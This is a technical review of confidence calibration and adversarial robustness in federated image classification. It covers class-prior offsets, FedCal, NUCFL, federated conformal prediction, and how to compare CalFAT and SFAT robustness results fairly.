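| Probability given to class A | Client with 90% A | Client with 10% A |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.947 | 0.182 |
| Network correct for equal priors, no offset | 0.667 | 0.667 |
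| The same network with the client's prior | 0.947 | 0.182 |
| Underconfident network, no offset | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Underconfident network with the client's prior | 0.931 | 0.143 |

The remaining errors are small here because the input is ambiguous, but they can be serious for clear images. Suppose the correct probability of A under equal priors is 0.99. The underconfident network gives 0.794, and applying the second client's prior reduces this to 0.30, so the client predicts B. The correct probability of A for that client is 0.917. Under the formula, this network never gives A a probability above 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. A client where A makes up less than a fifth of the data would therefore never predict A.

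A client should correct the network's confidence before adding the prior, for example by using $f_\theta(x)/T+\log p_i$ with $T<1$. This correction is only approximate, because the temperature that raises 0.6 to the correct 0.667 raises 0.8 to 0.91, when the correct value is 1. The validation data for choosing $T$ must have evenly distributed classes, or the client must include $\log p_i$ while fitting $T$. Otherwise $T$ will partly compensate for the missing prior.

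The confidence measurements above come from centralized models, and Chen and colleagues report accuracy but not ECE in their main experiments, so the combined effect of adversarial training and label skew at a client has to be inferred. If clients use an underconfident global model without restoring their priors, both adversarial training and the missing prior should make it underconfident when it predicts a client's common classes. When it predicts a client's rare classes, the missing prior makes it overconfident, and adversarial training offsets only part of that error. In the example, the model is 35 points underconfident at the first client and 42 points overconfident at the second, compared with 28 and 48.5 points for the network that is correct for equal priors.

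## Measuring and correcting confidence errors across clients

Adding back a client's class prior gives correct probabilities only if the network's confidence is already right. Several methods instead learn a correction from the clients' data, during or after training. Researchers developed these methods for ordinary federated training, and their main experiments include neither attacked images nor adversarially trained models, so we can only infer how well they would work after adversarial training. In FedCal, the best known of these methods, each client fits a small network that adjusts the model's confidence, and the server averages these networks.

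### Errors at each client and on the pooled data

Peng and colleagues define a separate calibration error for each client. Let $c(x)$ be the model's confidence in its predicted class $\hat y(x)$. The local calibration error at client $i$ is

$$\mathrm{CE}_i=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_i}\Big[\big(P_i(y=\hat y(x)\mid c(x))-c(x)\big)^2\Big]}.$$

The probability inside the brackets is the share of correct predictions among the client's inputs that receive the same confidence. The global calibration error applies the same formula to the pooled data. In their experiments, Peng and colleagues estimate both errors with the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages absolute gaps instead of squared ones.

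A low global calibration error can hide large errors at individual clients. Suppose two clients have equal amounts of data and the model always gives 0.8 confidence. If it is right 95% of the time at one client and 65% at the other, the global error is zero and both local errors are 15 points. With the same bins, a shared model's global ECE is never larger than the weighted average of the clients' ECEs, because pooling can cancel errors but not create them. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) similarly warns that averaging overconfident adapters (small trainable additions to a large model) can conceal errors that affect only some kinds of data.

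Both kinds of error grow with label skew. In Peng and colleagues' tests of plain FedAvg on SVHN, global ECE rose from 1.1% at β = 1 to 7.8% at β = 0.1, while accuracy fell from 93% to 79%. *Unlocking the Potential of Model Calibration in Federated Learning* (Chu, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports the same trend on MNIST with 50 clients. Global ECE was 0.9% with even labels, 1.9% at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, 3.0% at 0.1 and 6.2% at 0.05.

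Peng and colleagues found that confidence errors vary more between clients as skew increases. In a test with five MNIST clients, one client with skewed data was severely underconfident, while a client with evenly distributed data was well calibrated. Chu and colleagues, however, found that FedAvg models were overconfident on pooled CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images. If both problems occur in one federation, a single temperature that lowers confidence for every client will reduce the pooled error but worsen the underconfident client's calibration.

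### A lower bound that shrinks during training

Peng and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why skew harms global calibration. Let $G$ be an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between any client's class prior and the pooled prior. After $R$ rounds of FedAvg with more than two clients, there is a convex training objective for which the global calibration error satisfies

$$\overline{\mathrm{CE}}\;\ge\;\Omega\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{G/2}}{\mu R^2}\right).$$

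Here $\mu$ measures how sharply the objective curves around its minimum, and $\Omega$ means that the bound holds up to a constant factor. Peng and colleagues conclude that the error has an asymptotic lower bound even when the skew is limited. The bound shrinks with the square of the number of rounds, so going from 10 rounds to 100 makes it 100 times smaller. It therefore limits how fast the error can fall on the worst objective, but doesn't keep the error above any fixed positive value.

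Skew affects the bound much less than the number of rounds does. In the example of two clients with 90% and 10% of class A, $G$ is about 0.37. With ten equally common classes, $G$ reaches its maximum of log 10, or 2.30, when a client has a single class. The bound is then only 2.5 times as large as in the two-client example.

The proof starts from the fact that the model with the lowest pooled cross-entropy gives correct probabilities and so has no calibration error. It then shows that if the clients' priors differ by a limited amount, so do their gradients. The last step applies an existing result that FedAvg approaches the minimum no faster than $1/R^2$ on some objective whose clients' gradients differ within such a limit.

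This last step does not follow, because the existing result guarantees only that at least one slow objective meets the limit. Classification with skewed labels could meet it without being slow. The proof also replaces the calibration error with the distance between the model's probability and the correct probability for each input. That distance can be large even when the calibration error is zero, as with the equal-prior model, so a lower bound on the distance is not a lower bound on the calibration error. The measured errors are therefore better evidence of the harm than the theorem.

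### How FedCal corrects confidence

FedCal's correcting network, called a scaler, takes the model's logits and returns adjusted ones. It has two hidden layers of 64 units, which comes to about 5,500 parameters for ten classes, compared with one for temperature scaling. Peng and colleagues chose a larger scaler because they expected it to generalize better from a client's data to the pooled data. Each round has four steps:

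1. The server sends out the global model and the global scaler.
2. Each client reorders the hidden units of its own scaler to match the global scaler as closely as possible. Reordering does not change the scaler's output, but it puts similar units in the same position before averaging.
3. The client trains its copy of the model, then fits the scaler to minimize the cross-entropy on its own data.
4. The server averages the models, weighted by the amount of data, and the scalers, weighted equally.

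As published, the algorithm has each client fit its scaler to the model it has just trained, but then uses the averaged scaler to correct the averaged model. The client's model and the averaged model can behave very differently, especially on classes missing from the client's data.

A flexible scaler could also change which class ranks first, so FedCal preserves the order of the logits. It sorts them, multiplies each gap between neighbours by a positive number that the network outputs, and adds the gaps up again. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, both gaps are 1. If the network multiplies them by 0.5 and 2, the new logits are 2.5, 2 and 0, and the probabilities change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05. Temperature scaling multiplies both gaps by the same number.

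Preserving the order slightly worsens calibration. In a test on MNIST, removing the constraint lowered global ECE from 1.71% to 1.32%, but the share of images whose correct class was among the model's top three also fell, from 92.3% to 87.9%.

The constraint also prevents the scaler from fully correcting for a client's prior. With two classes, the predicted class must keep a probability of at least one half. At the client with 90% class A, the equal-prior model predicts B for the second kind of input with 66.7% confidence, but B is correct only 18.2% of the time. The scaler can lower the confidence only to 50%.

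Ordinary ECE is a misleading measure of this repair. In *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration*, Maddock, Cormode and Maple (2025) prefer class-wise ECE, a stricter measure. For each class, it groups all inputs into bins by the probability the model gives that class, then compares the average probability in each bin with how often the class is correct. It then averages the results over the classes. The table compares the two measures at the client with 90% class A.

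| | Accuracy | ECE | Class-wise ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-prior model | 66.7% | 0% | 35.6% |
| With the best order-preserving scaler | 66.7% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| With the client's prior restored | 90.0% | 0% | 0% |

The scaler brings the probabilities closer to the correct ones, but ECE rises because the errors no longer cancel out. Someone who looked only at ECE would reject a useful correction. Restoring the prior does better on every measure because it can change the predicted class.

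### The results behind the 47.66% reduction

Peng and colleagues trained 20 clients for up to 100 rounds, with five taking part in each. They compared FedCal with several other corrections, including one that applies every client's scaler to the global model and averages the probabilities. They also fitted a temperature on pooled validation data to show what would be possible without privacy constraints. The table averages their global ECE over β = 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

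| Data | No correction | Averaged probabilities | FedCal | Temperature fitted on pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.93% | 1.31% | 0.72% | 0.65% |
| SVHN | 3.70% | 1.14% | 0.84% | 0.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.88% | 7.18% | 4.44% | 3.60% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.10% | 18.32% | 8.64% | 4.31% |

FedCal's reported 47.66% reduction compares its mean error across all 16 settings with the mean error from averaging the probabilities. Nearly three quarters of the reduction comes from CIFAR-100, where the errors are largest. FedCal reduces the error by 53% on CIFAR-100, 45% on MNIST, 38% on CIFAR-10 and 27% on SVHN. If the percentage reductions in the 16 settings are weighted equally, their average is 37%.

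In four settings with mild skew, another method without pooled data had slightly lower error than FedCal, although Peng and colleagues say FedCal's is always the lowest. Their reported uncertainties don't help to judge such small differences. Each is about 24% of the corresponding ECE, from 0.12 for an ECE of 0.50 to 7.69 for one of 32.03, and variation between separate runs is unlikely to be so uniform.

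Others who tested FedCal found smaller benefits. On CIFAR-100 at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, it reduced global ECE from 20.45% to 7.50% in Peng and colleagues' experiments but only from 10.52% to 8.80% in Chu and colleagues'. Maddock and colleagues tested a version that fits the scalers only after training, over 12 rounds. With 100 clients and β = 0.1 on most data sets, it lowered class-wise ECE on CIFAR-10 from 8.11% to 4.39% but raised it on four of seven data sets, including MNIST (from 0.77% to 1.23%) and SVHN (from 2.05% to 2.47%). A single temperature that the clients fitted together did better than FedCal on six of the seven and reached 2.43% on CIFAR-10. FedCal's larger scaler may overfit each client's data, although fitting it only after training may also have hurt its results.

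Maddock and colleagues obtained their best results by having clients send counts instead of scalers. For each class, a client counts how many of its images in each probability bin belong to the class and how many do not. The server adds up the counts and replaces each probability with the share of images in its bin that belong to the class. This fits the pooled data well but can change predictions, and it lowered accuracy by more than a point on two data sets until they blended the new probabilities with the original ones. Like a shared temperature, this method does not adapt the probabilities to each client's class mix.

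### A scaler cannot recognize an attack

An attack changes how often the model is right at a given confidence. Suppose that when an adversarially trained model gives 0.70 confidence, it is right on 82% of unaltered images and 40% of attacked ones. A scaler fitted on unaltered images would raise the confidence to 0.82. That would remove the calibration error on unaltered images but increase it on attacked ones from 30 points to 42.

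A scaler that receives the same logits for an attacked image and an unaltered one has to return the same confidence for both. If one fifth of the images with those logits are attacked, the correct confidence for the mixture is about 0.74, but a client rarely knows what fraction is attacked. Most adversarially trained models are underconfident on unaltered images, so a scaler would usually raise their confidence, as in this example.

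Clients could fit scalers on attacked images instead of clean ones, but the attacks should target the averaged model that clients will use rather than a local model biased toward one client's common classes. A scaler that preserves the order of the class scores doesn't change true robust accuracy, because the same altered images cause errors with and without it. Measured robust accuracy can still rise if the scaler produces extreme confidences that weaken the attack's gradients.

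### Penalizing confidence errors during training

Chu and colleagues correct confidence while the clients train, so that they do not need held-out data. Their method, NUCFL, adds a penalty to each client's loss. In one version, the penalty is the difference between average accuracy and average confidence:

$$\mathcal{L}_i=\ell_{ce}+s_i\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_j=y_j]-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}c(x_j)\right|.$$

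Here $\ell_{ce}$ is the average cross-entropy over $N$ training examples. Small changes to the parameters do not usually change accuracy, so the penalty's gradient comes from the confidence. The penalty lowers confidence when average confidence is above accuracy and raises it when average confidence is below accuracy.

The weight $s_i$, between 0 and 1, is the similarity between the previous round's global update and the client's change in parameters since the round began. The client recalculates it at each local epoch. Chu and colleagues reason that a client moving in the same direction as the global model represents the pooled data well and should get a larger calibration penalty. A client moving in another direction gets a smaller penalty, so its training puts more emphasis on accuracy.

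The table shows their results for FedAvg with 50 clients at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Both penalties use the formula above, but the first has the same weight at every client.

| | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | FEMNIST accuracy | FEMNIST ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 61.34% | 10.52% | 90.95% | 4.17% |
| Same weight for all clients | 61.24% | 7.69% | 91.84% | 3.61% |
| Weighted by similarity | 62.05% | 6.14% | 91.63% | 3.52% |

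The penalty itself accounted for most of the reduction in ECE, and the similarity weights lowered it by a further 1.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 on FEMNIST. NUCFL also lowered ECE by 1.3 to 3.4 points on CIFAR-100 with four other federated algorithms, without reducing accuracy. Its benefit was smaller under extreme skew, where it reduced ECE from 6.22% to 5.20% on MNIST at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05.

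The similarity weights may have performed better because they are smaller. Chu and colleagues tried equal weights of 1, 5 and 10, whereas the similarity weights never exceed 1. An equal weight of 0.5 might have worked just as well. Their reversed test replaces each similarity with its reciprocal, so similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 become weights of 1.25 and 5. This reverses the order of the clients but also makes every penalty larger. ECE rose to 13.89%, worse than with no penalty, but either change could have caused the rise.

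With adversarial training, clients would have to choose whether to apply the penalty to attacked or unaltered images. Because robust accuracy is much lower than natural accuracy, a penalty on attacked images would pull confidence down and could leave the model underconfident on unaltered ones. Clients would probably need a separate penalty term for each type of image.

Robust overfitting would also make the correction less reliable, because confidence that matches robust accuracy on the training images would be too high on new attacked images. If the client drift that comes with stronger attacks makes the clients' updates less similar to the global update, NUCFL would reduce the penalty as calibration became harder.

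### Sets of labels with a coverage target

Conformal prediction avoids having to give one class a reliable confidence. It outputs a set of labels and aims to include the correct one in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. Nguyen, Wang and Ku (2026), in *Conformalized Neural Networks for Federated Uncertainty Quantification under Dual Heterogeneity*, propose a federated version called FedWQ-CP, which needs only one round of communication:

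1. Each client scores its labelled calibration images by how poorly the correct label fits. For classification, the score is the sum of the model's probabilities from the most likely class down to the correct one. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the second class is correct, the score is 0.9.
2. The client finds a threshold that covers the target share of its scores. For a 95% target and 99 images, this is the 95th smallest score.
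3. It sends the threshold and its number of calibration images to the server, which averages the thresholds weighted by those numbers.
4. For a new image, each client outputs every label with a score no higher than the average threshold. With a threshold of 0.92, the image in the first step would get a set of two labels.

For a single model, conformal prediction guarantees the target coverage if the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Skewed calibration data breaks this condition. Averaging thresholds also generally gives a different result from finding one threshold on the pooled scores. Nguyen and colleagues call the average a heuristic. They prove that coverage approaches the target if the calibration sets grow, the skew disappears and the averaged threshold approaches the pooled one, but they give no guarantee for finite data.

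Their experimental set-up is also easier than the usual federated one. The clients train different models on the same data, and the evaluation uses the same test set for every client. Only the calibration data is skewed, at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3, so the experiments do not cover models that have diverged because of skewed training data.

With six clients and a 95% target on CIFAR-10, coverage ranged from 95.8% to 96.6%. The prediction sets contained an average of 5.8 of the ten labels, compared with 6.5 for an earlier federated method and all ten for another. On MNIST, coverage was 99.8%, with an average of three digits per set. On TissueMNIST, a dataset of microscope images of kidney cells, coverage fell slightly short of the target at three clients, ranging from 94.1% to 94.7%.

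These figures do not measure coverage on each client's own class mix. If a threshold covers 100% of class A and 90% of class B, coverage is 95% when the classes are equally common, but 91% for a client whose data is 90% class B. Setting a threshold on each client's own data would fix this, but the threshold would be unreliable for a client with few calibration images.

An attack can push the correct label out of the set by raising that label's score. If the threshold excludes the correct label for 5% of unaltered images and an attack pushes it out for another 30%, coverage falls from 95% to 65%. Calibrating a single model on attacked images restores the coverage guarantee if the same attack is used at test time, because the calibration and test images are again exchangeable. A stronger attack can still reduce coverage. Calibrating on attacked images would also raise the threshold and so enlarge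 the sets, which already include more than half the classes on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

### A test of confidence at each client

To find out whether these corrections work after adversarial training, researchers would need to measure ECE at every client, on unaltered and attacked images, before and after correction. They could start with FedPGD and CalFAT models already trained on several different splits of the same data, then compare no correction, a shared temperature, each client's restored prior, FedCal's scalers and, in a separate training run, the NUCFL penalty. They would need to fit the temperatures and scalers twice, once on unaltered images and once on attacked images, and test them on separate images.

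Clients' test sets are often too small to measure calibration error reliably. If a client has 100 test images spread evenly over ten bins, and a perfectly calibrated model is right about 80% of the time in each bin, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 10%. With 10,000 images, it would produce about 1%. Under label skew, images of a class have the same distribution at every client, so researchers can instead use the pooled test set and weight each image of class $y$ by $p_i(y)/p(y)$ to match client $i$'s class mix. This also works for attacked images if researchers generate them against the model that client $i$ actually uses, including its prior and scaler.

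The test should include AutoAttack and an attack that changes the model's confidence without changing its prediction. The results should give each client's accuracy, ECE and class-wise ECE, and whether the model is overconfident or underconfident there, since an average could hide the worst cases. If a correction fitted on unaltered images lowers calibration error on those images but raises it under attack, clients cannot safely use it where they expect attacks. A correction passes if it lowers class-wise ECE on unaltered images without raising it on attacked images at any client.

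## How far the reported robustness figures can be compared

On CIFAR-10 with skewed labels, Chen and colleagues measured a natural accuracy of 46.96% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 22.47% for plain federated adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues obtained 58.13% and 29.17% with nominally the same method. The difference of 6.7 points under AutoAttack is much larger than the 0.4 points that CalFAT gains over this baseline or the 2.5 points that SFAT gains. A higher score in one paper than in the other is therefore not evidence that a method is more robust.

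| | CalFAT experiments | SFAT experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Dirichlet, β = 0.1 | $s\%$ split, $s=2$ |
| Clients | 5 | 5 |
| Images per client | 4,418 to 14,309 | 10,000 |
| Client-class pairs without images | 18 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Network | small convolutional network | NIN, a different convolutional network |
| Training | 150 rounds of 1 epoch | 100 rounds of 10 epochs |
| Natural accuracy | 46.96% | 58.13% |
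| PGD-20 | 26.74% | 32.56% |
| AutoAttack | 22.47% | 29.17% |

### Split, network and number of clients

The way labels are split among clients probably explains much of the gap, because the order of the two sets of results reverses when labels are evenly distributed. Plain federated adversarial training then scores 75.89% on unaltered images and 42.16% against PGD-20 in the CalFAT experiments, compared with 69.35% and 37.43% in the SFAT experiments. Label skew lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 29 points in the CalFAT experiments and by 11 in the SFAT experiments.

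The $s\%$ split is more skewed by one measure, though, which is the share of a client's images that would have to change class to make its mix even. This share is 72% for every client in the $s\%$ split and averages 65% in the default Dirichlet split. It may matter more that every client in the $s\%$ split has at least 100 images of each class. That many shared images per class were enough for most of the improvement that Dang and colleagues measured.

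The choice of network also has a large effect on the figures. At β = 0.1, Chen and colleagues measured a natural accuracy of 47.21% for FedPGD with the small network, 62.21% with VGG-8 and 65.48% with ResNet-18. Among the seven methods they compared, FedPGD ranked third in accuracy under the PGD-20 attack on the two smaller networks and last on ResNet-18. CalFAT ranked first on all three. The number of local training epochs seems to matter less, since cutting it from ten to one hardly changed the baseline's results in the SFAT experiments.

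Both papers used five clients in their main CIFAR-10 tests, but adding clients affects their results very differently. With 20 and 50 clients, FedPGD's natural accuracy falls to 29.38% and 27.73% under the Dirichlet split, while Zhu and colleagues report 60.55% and 56.74% for the same numbers of clients. They say they kept the other basic settings unchanged, but the $s\%$ formula gives less skew as clients are added. If $s$ stayed at 2, each client in the 50-client test would have received 100 − 49 × 2 = 2% of each of its own classes, the same share as every other client, so the test had no label skew.

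The attacks on SVHN also differ in strength. The attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255 in the CalFAT experiments but only 4/255 in the SFAT experiments, so CalFAT's 41.68% against PGD-20 and SFAT's 72.04% can't be compared directly. Scores can also be similar by coincidence. On CIFAR-100, the two baselines have natural accuracies of 33.96% and 34.63%, although one set-up has five clients and a small network and the other has 20 clients and ResNet-18.

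Testing at a different round can change robust accuracy by more than any of the reported gains. In one SFAT experiment, robust accuracy fell by 13 points between the best round and the last. The printed figures also need checking, since the same SFAT model appears to have a PGD-20 accuracy of 37.17% in one table and 36.17% in another, with every other score identical.

### Results from other groups

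Other papers report much lower scores for FedPGD than CalFAT does. CalFAT reports 65.48% natural accuracy for FedPGD with ResNet-18 at β = 0.1. PM-AFL++ reports 28.82% at the same β, with a network about the size of ResNet-18. FatCC reports 23.94% under milder skew, using ResNet-18 but only a fifth of the training images. A large gain over a baseline this weak may come partly from better training in general. PM-AFL++ reaches 47.88%, which is 19 points above FedPGD in the same experiments but well below FedPGD's score in CalFAT.

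The FedCART experiments tested CalFAT independently, on long-tailed data with milder label skew. CalFAT again outperformed plain federated adversarial training, both on unaltered images and under PGD-20, where it scored 30.04% against 24.69%.

CalFAT's 5-point lead under PGD-20 probably disappeared under stronger attacks. The published averages over FGSM, PGD-20, CW and AutoAttack are 25.98% for CalFAT and 24.71% for the plain method. Multiplying each average by four and subtracting the PGD-20 score leaves totals of 73.9 for CalFAT and 74.2 for the plain method across the other three attacks. CalFAT's FGSM accuracy was almost certainly higher, given its PGD-20 lead, so its combined accuracy under CW and AutoAttack must have been lower. If FGSM accuracy exceeded PGD-20 accuracy by as much as in the original CalFAT experiments, the average under CW and AutoAttack was about 20% for CalFAT and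 24% for the plain method. These figures are weak evidence of a reversal, because the summary they come from contradicts itself elsewhere, but they don't support a lead under AutoAttack either.

The original papers do not rank CalFAT against SFAT. Chen and colleagues did not include SFAT among their baselines, and Zhu and colleagues mainly compare SFAT with the same adversarial training using ordinary averaging. The two methods could also work together, because CalFAT changes the clients' loss and SFAT changes how the server weights the clients' updates.

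### Why a gain under PGD can shrink under AutoAttack

Accuracy under one attack is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because the attack may miss some adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy is lower than PGD-20 accuracy by 4.3 points for FedPGD and 8.2 points for CalFAT. The same gap grows from 3.4 to 5.5 points when SFAT replaces ordinary averaging. SFAT changes neither the logits nor the clients' losses, so a PGD gain can shrink under AutoAttack even without a logit correction.

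One ordinary explanation is that a method moves many images just far enough to survive PGD-20. Suppose PGD-20 can reduce the correct class's lead over its nearest rival by 0.9, and the strongest possible attack can reduce it by 1. An image with a lead of 0.95 survives PGD-20 but not the stronger attack. A method that brings many images into this band will lose more of its gain under the stronger attack, even if its gradients are perfectly informative.

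The cross-entropy loss can also make poor use of informative gradients, because it raises all the wrong logits at once, in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose a model gives a cat photograph equal probabilities of being a dog or a deer, and brightening one pixel raises the dog logit and lowers the deer logit by the same amount. If the pixel has no effect on the other logits, the two effects cancel and PGD leaves it alone, even though changing it in either direction would bring one of the two wrong logits closer to the cat logit. The CW loss avoids this cancellation because it raises only the highest wrong logit.

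CalFAT's lead over FedPGD falls from 4.4 points under PGD-20 to 0.3 under CW. CW also follows gradients, so the network's gradients are good enough for it to find many adversarial examples that PGD-20 misses. Broken gradients inside the network are therefore unlikely to explain the drop, but a problem in the softmax, which the CW loss bypasses, is still possible. Rescaling the logits and running PGD again could test for this.

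### Confidence that makes attacks fail

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) shows how misleading the softmax can be in text classifiers. The researchers trained a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative and attacked it with programs that replace words or alter letters, selecting each change by its effect on the model's output. They then divided the trained model's logits by a very small or very large temperature and repeated the attacks.

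Temperature scaling does not change the predicted class, so the original and rescaled models have the same true robustness. Yet accuracy under TextFooler, a word-replacement attack, rose from 17.82% to 54.35% with a small temperature and an average confidence of 99.98%. At such high confidence, most changes to the text barely change the probabilities, so the attack has little to guide its search.

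To expose the false gain, Raina and colleagues fitted a temperature on labelled validation data and attacked the recalibrated model. They then ran the unmodified model on the reviews altered by the attack. In a slower variant, they chose the temperature that made an attack most successful on validation data. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy under TextFooler, then under DeepWordBug, an attack that alters letters.

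| Model | Ordinary attack | With a fitted temperature | With a temperature tuned against an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.82 / 20.11% | | |
| Made overconfident | 54.35 / 65.60% | 17.82 / 21.64% | 17.82 / 21.06% |
| Made underconfident | 20.98 / 32.18% | 21.89 / 31.52% | 17.82 / 21.98% |
| Danskin adversarial training | 56.54 / 66.73% | 18.36 / 22.89% | 18.88 / 22.28% |

The training method in the last row normalizes gradients, which unintentionally distorted the model's confidence in its predictions, pushing it to almost 100%. The model's apparent threefold gain in robustness under TextFooler nearly disappeared once the attacker adjusted the temperature.

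Underconfidence had a smaller effect but was harder to correct. Fitting the temperature to ordinary validation data did not help, but tuning it against an attack removed nearly all of the false gain. Raina and colleagues suggest that their optimizer had difficulty finding a temperature between 0 and 1, the narrow range needed to correct an underconfident model.

Gains from rescaled logits are sometimes real. Dividing the logits by 200 throughout training raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.79% to 26.83%, even after the attacker had fitted a temperature. The network had to spread its logits further apart to compensate, which changed its parameters as well as its final output.

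### Offsets and scalers under attack

Raina and colleagues tested neither images nor federated training, so applying their findings to federated image classifiers is an inference. PGD on images uses only the sign of each gradient, so a very small gradient doesn't weaken the attack until the computer rounds it to zero. Robustness can still be overstated, since the digit classifier of Zizzo and colleagues lost almost all its apparent robustness once they rescaled its logits.

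An order-preserving scaler such as FedCal's leaves true robust accuracy unchanged, so any change in the measured figure comes from how well the attack works. A good scaler could even lower the figure by correcting overconfidence that had weakened the attack. Testers can attack the model with and without the scaler and count an image as robust only if both attacks fail, because an adversarial example for one version also works on the other.

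Unlike a scaler, a client's logit offset can change the prediction. To check such a client, a tester should divide the complete scores, $f_\theta(x)+\log p_i$, by the temperature. Dividing only $f_\theta(x)$ would move the decision boundary, and the attack would then target a different classifier. The offset is less likely than a scaler to produce extreme confidence. With a floor of 0.001 on the class shares, it changes the difference between two logits by at most 6.9, while a scaler can multiply every difference by a large number.

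Low confidence may be the more common problem, since most adversarially trained image models are underconfident on unaltered images. FatCC could add to it because it multiplies some logits by as much as 10 during training but not at deployment. The network can then fit its training images with small logits, which produce low confidence once they are no longer multiplied. A temperature fitted on unaltered images may not be enough to correct for this, so testers should also try several temperatures and keep the most damaging result.

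### Attacks made on another client's model

An attacker may not have the victim's exact model. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, study a client that creates adversarial examples on its own local model and sends them to other clients. They assume FedProx training in which clients use different local parameters.

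They measure transfer by how similar the loss on an adversarial example $x'$ is for the attacker's parameters $\theta_A$ and the victim's $\theta_V$. If the loss cannot change faster than a constant $L$ times the distance between the parameters, then

$$|\ell(f_{\theta_A}(x'),y)-\ell(f_{\theta_V}(x'),y)|\le L\,\lVert\theta_A-\theta_V\rVert .$$

Xiong and colleagues then bound this distance using the difference between the two clients' class mixes. As printed, their formula sums the differences in class shares before taking the absolute value, which always gives zero because each client's shares sum to one. Taking the absolute value of each difference before summing repairs the bound. The repaired bound shows that clients with similar class mixes should have similar losses, but it does not show that different mixes prevent transfer.

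Their experiments provide some evidence for that. Attacks succeeded less often as the distance between the models grew, and the loss gap tended to widen with the difference in class mix, with rank correlations above 0.4 on one data set and above 0.5 on the other. They conclude that skew makes transferred attacks slightly less effective against undefended models. The accuracy tables can't confirm this because undefended models score below 1% with or without skew.

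Skew weakens the defence far more than the attack. The table gives results for VGG11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The transferred images were generated with VMI-FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM. The filtered version adds a learned filter that reweights components of each image before classification.

| | Even labels, natural | Even labels, transferred attack | Skewed labels, natural | Skewed labels, transferred attack |
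|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 94.49% | below 1% | 87.01% | below 1% |
| Federated adversarial training | 93.53% | 81.57% | 86.14% | 47.52% |
| With the filter | 92.62% | 83.26% | 83.56% | 52.58% |

Some of the 34-point fall for federated adversarial training may have causes other than label skew. Clients trained for one local epoch per round with even labels and three with skewed ones, and the tables don't specify which of three Dirichlet settings applies. The filter's 5-point gain under skew also needs testing against an attacker who knows about the filter. Accuracy under transferred attacks isn't comparable with the AutoAttack scores above, because AutoAttack uses the victim's exact parameters.

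Restored priors and local scalers fall between these two cases, because the attacker has the shared network but may not know the victim's offset. The attacker could try several plausible class mixes with little compute, so keeping the offset secret is a weak defence.

### A protocol for comparable results

A fair comparison of CalFAT and SFAT could proceed as follows:

1. Divide CIFAR-10 evenly, with the $s\%$ split at $s=2$, and with Dirichlet splits at β = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. Draw at least five splits at each β, publish which images each client receives, and use the same splits for every method.
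2. Train FedPGD, CalFAT, SFAT and a combination of CalFAT and SFAT on both the small network and ResNet-18. Give each method the same number of rounds, local epochs and tuning runs. Test the last round and a round chosen on separate validation data, and report both.
3. Attack the complete model that each client would use, including any offset or scaler, with a limit of 8/255. Run PGD-20, CW and AutoAttack, then repeat PGD-20 with the final scores divided by temperatures of 0.1, 1 and 10 and by a fitted temperature.
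4. Add adversarial examples made on other clients' local models. If these fool the victim more often than attacks with full knowledge of its model, the direct attacks are failing to find adversarial examples that exist.
5. Count an image as robust only if every attack fails. Report natural and robust accuracy for each class and each client, weighting the classes by that client's mix, and give the worst client's scores as well as the average.
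6. Report ECE and class-wise ECE for each client on unaltered and attacked images.

Comparing methods split by split removes the variation that comes from some splits being harder for every method. The number of splits needed then depends on how much the difference between two methods varies across splits. If that difference has a standard deviation of 1 point, five splits give a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.2 points, which would be enough to detect a gain as large as SFAT's 2.5 points under AutoAttack. Detecting a gain as small as CalFAT's 0.4 points would take more than 20 splits.
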